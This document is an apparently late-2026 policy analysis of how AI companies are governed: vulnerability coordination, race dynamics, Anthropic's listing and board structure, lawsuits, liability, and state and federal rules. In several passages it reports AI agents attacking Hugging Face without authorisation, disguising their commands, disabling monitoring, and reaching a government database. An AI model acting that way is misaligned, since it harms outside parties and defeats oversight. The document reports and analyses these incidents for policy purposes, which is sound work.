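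Suppose a water utility uses an AI model to scan its control software and finds a flaw in an open-source component. It can report the flaw through a tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that the tool is designed to spot duplicate reports and help confirm that a flaw is real. Both functions matter more when dozens of organisations scan the same code with similar models, because the volunteers who maintain it could otherwise spend their time reading duplicate reports. The clearinghouse then ranks the flaw against others, coordinates a repair with the maintainers and helps distribute the patch, which the utility still has to install.

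Gold Eagle cannot make anyone carry out those last steps. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate repairs, not to order them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before", but did not say how many flaws had been received or fixed. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, since Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

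Companies may hesitate to take part. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting its own flaws might invite lawsuits or attention from its regulator. A central list of unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target for hackers. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) describes a November incident in the systems of its financial crime unit, FinCEN. That does not show that Gold Eagle's data leaked, but companies have reason to ask how the Treasury protects what they report. The NSA's membership is another concern, because the agency gathers some foreign intelligence by exploiting software flaws and may not want every flaw repaired quickly.

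### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months". They give no measurement, but Kimi K3 launched three months after Mythos Preview was announced, which fits their estimate. The lag in hacking skill may be longer.

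Whether three months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they have to repair 10,000 serious flaws, about as many as Project Glasswing had found by late May. Maintainers write patches for 1,500 flaws a month, and hospitals and utilities take two months to install each patch. Only patches written in the first month would be installed within three months, so defenders would repair 1,500 of the 10,000 flaws in time. The patching rate and installation time are invented, but the example shows which delays matter most.

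| Situation | Lag | Patches per month | Installation delay | Flaws still open when the lag ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 months | 1,500 | 2 months | 8,500 |
| Patches written twice as fast | 3 months | 3,000 | 2 months | 7,000 |
| Installation twice as fast | 3 months | 1,500 | 1 month | 7,000 |
| Lag twice as long | 6 months | 1,500 | 2 months | 4,000 |
| All three improvements | 6 months | 3,000 | 1 month | 0 |

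Extra time helps more than faster patching here because slow installation uses up most of the original three months. This gives some support to early restraint. But if defenders had to wait a month to use the new model, they would repair none of the flaws in time, so a policy that delays everyone's access equally would waste part of the buffer. The calculation also slightly overstates how well defenders would do, because attackers can compare old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, which puts people who are slow to install it at risk before the lag ends.

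Large technology firms can often patch their software within days, while a rural hospital may have nobody to do it. The June order in the Federal Register directs officials to help such hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A technician who installs updates may help these organisations more than another model that finds flaws.

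### Sudden harms and agents without users

A buffer helps only if defenders know it has begun. AI skills develop unevenly, so a model that is ordinary in most fields can be exceptional in one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they underplayed this unevenness and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Some weaknesses also take much longer to fix than software flaws. If a model helped someone design a new pathogen, defenders might need years to build vaccine capacity and install better ventilation, so investigating the first attack would be a poor substitute for having made those preparations beforehand.

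Agents that act on their own are even harder to govern through controls on use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had given them permission to enter. This happened during an evaluation, so there was no customer account to close and no harmful purpose to detect in a user's request. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that a company would not trust a system with important decisions until it had behaved reliably in less important ones. That is a sensible account of how organisations adopt products, but it doesn't cover an attack that happened before any question of adoption arose.

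Kapoor and Narayanan changed part of their position in September because of such incidents. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now call for standards on how AI companies organise themselves and for more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that restrict what an agent can do even if it has the wrong goals. They also think companies should be liable for what their agents do. This moves them substantially towards governing development, although they still do not want governments to restrict which capabilities a company may build.

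They maintain that the incidents otherwise support their view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, so society had a warning and reacted strongly. That describes the summer of 2026 fairly, but it is weaker as a forecast, because METR found that some agents were already disguising their commands. A critic in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection to the whole framework, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) himself defended the framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

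### If upstream control fails

Defenders of this approach reasonably reply that controls on development fail too. A thief may copy the weights, a foreign company may train a comparable model, or better algorithms may make the capability cheap. A government that had relied on keeping the model scarce would then face an attack with its hospitals and power grid as vulnerable as before. A repaired software flaw or a DNA screening system helps whether the danger comes from an American company, a Chinese one, a thief or an escaped AI agent. No one can recall published weights, so defences like these are almost the only measures left against capabilities that people can already download.

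Defenders have some structural advantages in software. For years, automated tools have found bugs on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these tools came to be used mainly for defense because a system's owners can examine it more closely than outsiders can. This followed a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance again.

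Resilience is also politically difficult. An official can restrict one company with a letter, but protecting thousands of hospitals requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and years of routine work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has been bad at this. In November they joined Rishi Bommasani in founding STABL, a research organisation, partly to work on resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central".

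Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme would be useful even if they are wrong about AI. Early warning systems, stronger defences and better technical expertise in government would help against a superintelligent system as well as an ordinary criminal. The disagreement is over a group of measures that includes open model releases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would stop future releases but leave earlier weights in circulation, so the case for caution is stronger for open releases than for the rest of the programme.

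### Which harms this stage can handle

Once a model is in use, governments and companies can manage misuse better than other routes to harm, especially when the developer hosts the model or the attacker needs physical materials. They have less control when an attacker can download the model and exploit outdated software. They could still prevent many such attacks, but only if the software is fixed before the capability to exploit it spreads.

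Loss of control is only partly manageable once a model is in use. Secure networks can slow an escaped agent and limit the damage, and a developer can shut down an agent that misbehaves while working for a customer. Preventing an escape during training or testing depends on the developer's own containment. If an agent copied its weights to machines elsewhere, withdrawing customer access would not stop it.

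Governing use is least effective against an extreme concentration of power. The people who could abuse an unreleased model also run the monitoring system, and sector regulators may not know that the model exists. Wider availability would eventually end these insiders' exclusive access, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models. But the three-month lag is measured from the day Anthropic announced its model, while insiders' advantage begins when they first use a model, which may be months before it is announced.

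## Do commercial incentives push AI companies towards caution or away from it?

Another month of testing costs an AI company money, but most of the people it protects are not the company's customers. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, but that the rush adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing other people $300 billion. The expected harm is $3 billion, three times the gain. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is $300 million, so releasing early still looks profitable. That changes only if it expects to pay at least a third of the damage. A company can therefore calculate correctly and still take a risk whose expected harm to others exceeds its own gain.

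A company that waits may also lose the market to a competitor. The danger this adds depends on how many competitors there are, how much each minds losing, and what they know about one another.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these factors into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

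A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number µ is how much skill matters, and when it is large, cutting corners rarely changes who comes first.

At the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In one case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n equally careful teams then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it would have won one race in n anyway and now runs an extra risk of disaster in those races. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If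 that number exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two companies, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each company wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But if one company cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, it would win 59.5 per cent of the time and raise its payoff to about 0.54. The other would then cut its own safety, and both would continue until they reached 0.5, where a further cut would lower the payoff of the company that made it.

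If enmity falls to 0.5, the same two companies choose complete safety. The loser now keeps half the value of winning, so the cut to 0.9 would lower a company's payoff from 0.75 to about 0.74. Applying the paper's formulas to two and five companies, again with µ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Companies | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
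|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More companies mean more danger throughout this table. The exception is when µ is large and each company knows only its own capability, because then only weak companies gamble, and a weak company seldom beats many rivals.

Knowing more about rivals' capability can make companies less cautious. A company that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. AI companies publish test results with every new model and watch one another closely, so they are nearest to the last column. The information in the model concerns only capability, so this is not an argument for secrecy about safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium.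 Such a deal would be easier to keep if someone could check each team's precautions.

The percentages are not forecasts. Real companies release one AI model after another and share the market, so losing one round is rarely final, and they can learn from small accidents. But the race model also understates the danger in two ways. It assumes that the winner loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster, whereas a real company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does. It also leaves out everyone who was not in the race.

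### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that competition can make companies less careful, but argues that it can also spread good practice. When an engineer joins Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the measure after a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and any company can copy a safety technique that Anthropic publishes. In the racing model, precautions would then add to a company's score, because they attract people who make it more capable.

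He admits that a company following this strategy can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Only Anthropic and its recruits know what was said in those conversations, so the companies' published safety policies are better evidence. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's account. However, the British government had asked companies to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write them at the next summit in Seoul, so governments may deserve much of the credit.

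Events in 2026 are just as hard to attribute to imitation. OpenAI paused training after its own agents had attacked another company, and that attack is enough to explain the pause without any influence from Anthropic. If other companies now follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators, pressure from the White House will be part of the reason.

Companies can also lower their safety standards to match their competitors'. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

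### Anthropic's promises and its stock market listing

Anthropic is the obvious test of both accounts. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. We would expect this under the racing model, since a company that stops alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on. It is harder to reconcile with the race to the top, because the company that meant to lead by example withdrew its most demanding commitment.

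In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as a plan to win by "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) and a warning that the business would otherwise lose to its rivals. On his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The filing also shows why slowing down could become expensive for Anthropic. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic can meet these leases only if it keeps growing fast, which requires models that customers prefer to its competitors'. However, Mowshowitz calculates that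 it had $131 billion in hand before the listing and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

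A day earlier the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised a public protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It argues that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

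*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three specific charges against Anthropic: that it presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's independent reading of the filing supports the first charge. But the statement's preface describes Anthropic's rivals as running the same race. Its objection is that only Anthropic sells itself on safety, which is more about honesty than relative risk and gives no reason to think that OpenAI or xAI is safer. Such a mixed group would also find it hard to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

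Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. He had no agreement from his competitors, so a strict version of the racing model would not have predicted the delay. Yet Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay and could afford it. So far the company has made sacrifices whose size it controls, and it has removed the promise that might have forced it to make a larger one.

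### What public benefit status and safety-minded boards can do

Directors of an ordinary American company are expected to serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation have a wider legal duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

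The legal duty to weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders protects directors who choose caution. If they postpone a profitable model and the share price falls, they can cite that duty in their defence. It does little to compel caution, because directors can still decide that speed serves humanity better. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent could not sue for breach of this duty.

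Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board, and a board majority can postpone a model or replace the chief executive, so the trust has more power than an advisory committee. The founders hold a special share that carries no right to profits but has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees have a separate class of stock that votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

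Even before the listing, the trust lacked a working majority on the board. In October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four of the seven board seats for the trust, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

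OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors and has a safety committee with a veto, according to Fortune (2026). According to a Harvard law paper described in the article, such guardians may not help, and can hurt investors while still bringing about the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, so nobody outside can easily replace them if their judgement proves poor.

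The best-known test of a safety-minded board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. A board that wants to stop a model needs to keep enough staff and funding to run the company afterwards.

### Pressure from staff

AI companies have reason to listen to their researchers, who are scarce and can usually get a job at a rival. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

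The employees addressed their letter to the government, which suggests they doubted that their own company could safely slow down alone. The racing model supports that doubt, because restraint puts a company at a disadvantage unless others are bound as well. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown about six weeks later. He gave other reasons for changing his mind, but he competes to employ these people and could hardly have ignored the letter.

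Other employees gave up on persuading their companies and left. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

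A resignation can reveal something to the public that no risk report contains. It also removes someone who might have objected at the next meeting, and the replacement may be less worried. Bengio's advice therefore works best if more people leave than a company can replace, because a few departures a month could make the company less careful.

Owning shares can make employees either more or less willing to press their company for caution. An employee with valuable shares can afford to resign on principle, but loses money if a delay lowers the share price. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at a high valuation when they backed Altman against the board. Their motives were surely mixed, but the episode is a reason not to assume that employees will always side with caution.

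### What a fine costs

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, or about $1 million every five minutes.

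Only one company would pay, out of its profit. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion came to about $127,000 a minute, and its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent. The maximum first fine would therefore equal about eight minutes of its revenue, or 72 minutes of its adjusted operating profit. If breaking a rule raised its revenue by 1 per cent for one day, Anthropic would take in an extra $1.8 million.

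Losing access to the market is a far bigger threat than a small fine. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's growth in the third quarter at 45 per cent, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If the export controls that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June cost the company only 1 per cent of its revenue in that time, it lost about $23 million. A small fine may still matter because it puts a violation on the public record, which plaintiffs can use in a later lawsuit for much more money.

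### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law.

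The case depends heavily on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and counts the attack among 80 known "loss of control" incidents. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the coverage does not explain what the 80 are. OpenAI answers that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company also says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

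The possible penalty is uncertain because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the court has to decide what counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, the maximum would be $1.75 million. If it found that OpenAI had misled ten million Californians about safety and counted each of them, the maximum would be $25 billion, though a judge could set a much lower sum. The profits from an internal test are also hard to calculate, because no customer paid for it.

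A court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than any money the company had to pay. The court could require stronger containment or monitoring during training and evaluation. But judges would have to set technical requirements case by case, and only after an incident.

Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such disclosures help plaintiffs, a company's lawyers may advise it to investigate less or publish less. Mandatory reporting would weaken this perverse incentive, because every company would have to disclose the same kinds of incident and failing to do so would be an offence.

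OpenAI's objection to being singled out has less force against a suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. It alleges, among other incidents, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want court orders, which could bind all five developers. That would ease the racing problem, since no defendant would have to take precautions that the others don't.

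Florida has sued Altman as well as OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT, according to the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An executive can dismiss a fine against the company as a business expense much more easily than a judgment against himself.

### Liability and insurance for very large harms

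If courts made companies pay for all the harm they caused, the early release in the $300 billion example would no longer be profitable, because the company would expect to lose $3 billion to gain $1 billion. In practice, victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, or that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so the owners of a firm with $20 billion in assets lose the same amount whether it causes $30 billion or $300 billion of damage.

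Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for the risk before releasing the model. An insurer covering the whole $300 billion would want at least $3 billion for taking on that 1 per cent risk, and would have its own reason to inspect the company's tests and charge less for better containment. But insurers have almost no history of serious AI accidents from which to estimate the odds, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident, while capping what they owe in total. The cap keeps the industry insurable but leaves part of the risk with the public.

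Liability is most useful for smaller incidents, because no payment could compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI or a successful coup, and there might be no independent court left to order compensation. Liability for smaller incidents still helps prevent these larger ones where both have the same causes, such as a test environment that fails to confine the AI agents running in it.

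### What customers and investors reward

Customers punish unreliable products. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or hides its mistakes, so developers can earn money by fixing some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Customers can also switch quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how long Fable keeps customers' data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

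But customers care about what a model does to them. They would notice if an agent deleted their files, but if it broke into another company's server to finish a job, they might see only that it had done the job well. They also have no experience of models that developers use only internally. In the third quarter, buyers were rewarding capability as well as reliability, and OpenAI gained ground in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

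A fall in the share price can cost investors more than any current fine would cost the company. At Anthropic's first-day value, a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, 17,500 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Securities law also makes a company liable if it hides important risks from the people buying its shares, which leads companies to publish long warnings about risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

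Large pension funds own shares across the whole economy, so a major accident would cost them money and they have reason to want every AI company to be careful. They have little formal power to insist on this at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1 per cent of general votes and can protect management from both impatient and cautious shareholders. Outside investors can express a view mainly by buying or selling shares. In the week before the listing, the nonprofits sued Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety's coalition called it unsafe. Investors still bought every share on offer, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day.

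## Which political institutions can bind AI companies?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, no authority could hold the company to it, because the promise was voluntary. A company cannot drop a law, but the law may still fail to constrain it. That depends on the size of the penalty, whether the law applies before release, whether officials have staff who can check what the company tells them, and how fast they can act. As of 6 December 2026, no institution did well on all four.

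| Institution | Legal force now | Stage it reaches | Technical staff | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive | Export controls bind; the September accord with six companies does not | Mainly release; the accord also covers internal monitoring | CAISI and the NSA | Hours for an export order, three months for the accord's first deadlines |
| California | Binding since January 2026 | Release, with some reporting on internal use | Emergency officials, who rely on companies' own tests | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
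| New York and Illinois | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as California | A new state office in New York, private auditors in Illinois | Incident reports within 72 hours in New York; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| US Congress | None; three bills | Internal use as well as release, in the strongest bill | Government testers or private assessors, depending on the bill | Most of the strongest bill would start 18 months after passage |
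| European Union | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | From training onwards, for models meant for the EU market | The Commission's AI Office and outside experts | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| China | Binding for public services; a broader law is planned | Public release and some exports | Regulators who review services before launch | Orders can be quick; the new law has no date |
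| Britain | No law specific to frontier models | Tests that companies agree to | AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff | International principles planned for 2027 |

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump, and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The companies committed to adopt technical controls on their models, monitor the models internally, bring in independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. The controls are supposed to track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to keep it from breaking into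 other systems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after the companies met its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

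The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, ask it to examine one model and receive the report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The company also chooses the auditor and writes its own minimum standards.

The accord's commitment to internal monitoring may be more useful than it looks, if the monitors have any power. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Those staff saw a problem but lacked the authority to stop work, and the accord lets each company decide how much of that authority to give its monitors.

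Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. A broken public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on a claim of deception. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, and did not include the Federal Trade Commission.

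Executive Order 14409 also made the review of new models voluntary. The executive's binding power over frontier developers is therefore the kind it used in June, when export controls took Fable 5 offline within hours. No other institution can act that quickly. But companies cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen, and officials can use this power only against dangers they have heard about.

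### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 addresses the second of these problems by letting companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while requiring them to disclose evidence that state officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma behind the law, which is that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

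Every developer above the 10^26 threshold must publish information about each new model and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow the safety frameworks they publish and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report such dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

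New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million threshold for its main duties. Covered developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, with similar duties for large developers. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

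These laws reach further into companies than most earlier rules did, but they define an incident narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an incident under the state laws generally has to involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone. It would probably count under California's law only because some agents disguised their commands. The law's clause on deception also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that the disguised commands did not show this. The law may therefore not require companies to report the kind of near miss that regulators could learn most from.

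Revenue is also an awkward test of size, because a company that kept its best model for its own research might sell very little and so escape the duties meant for large developers, including the reports on internal use. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft published in June 2026, would have widened this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

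The draft's penalties were much tougher than those in the three state frameworks. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the state limits at between $1 million and $3 million, whereas the draft allowed $1 million per violation for each day it continued. That daily fine would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate, which is still affordable, but a company that continued one violation for a year could owe $365 million.

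California may soon go beyond disclosure. On 18 November the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and at release, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. The state has recently passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, which would supply some of the necessary expertise. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has defined what evidence would justify a shutdown. Without a definition, an official might have only an hour to decide whether an incident is an emergency, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test environment, while the company's lawyers argue that it is not.

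California can enforce more today than any other state, because its law, SB 53, is in force and many leading developers have their headquarters there. But the law mostly requires companies to be honest. If a company publishes a framework that permits a dangerous training run and then follows it, the state cannot use the law to stop the run.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give a federal agency the power to bind AI companies, but it has lately been quicker to write AI bills than to pass them. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how two representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, took the frontier provisions out of a 269-page June draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills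 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Three bills now deal with frontier models directly. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three representatives have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place. They differ on who tests the models and how early the rules apply.

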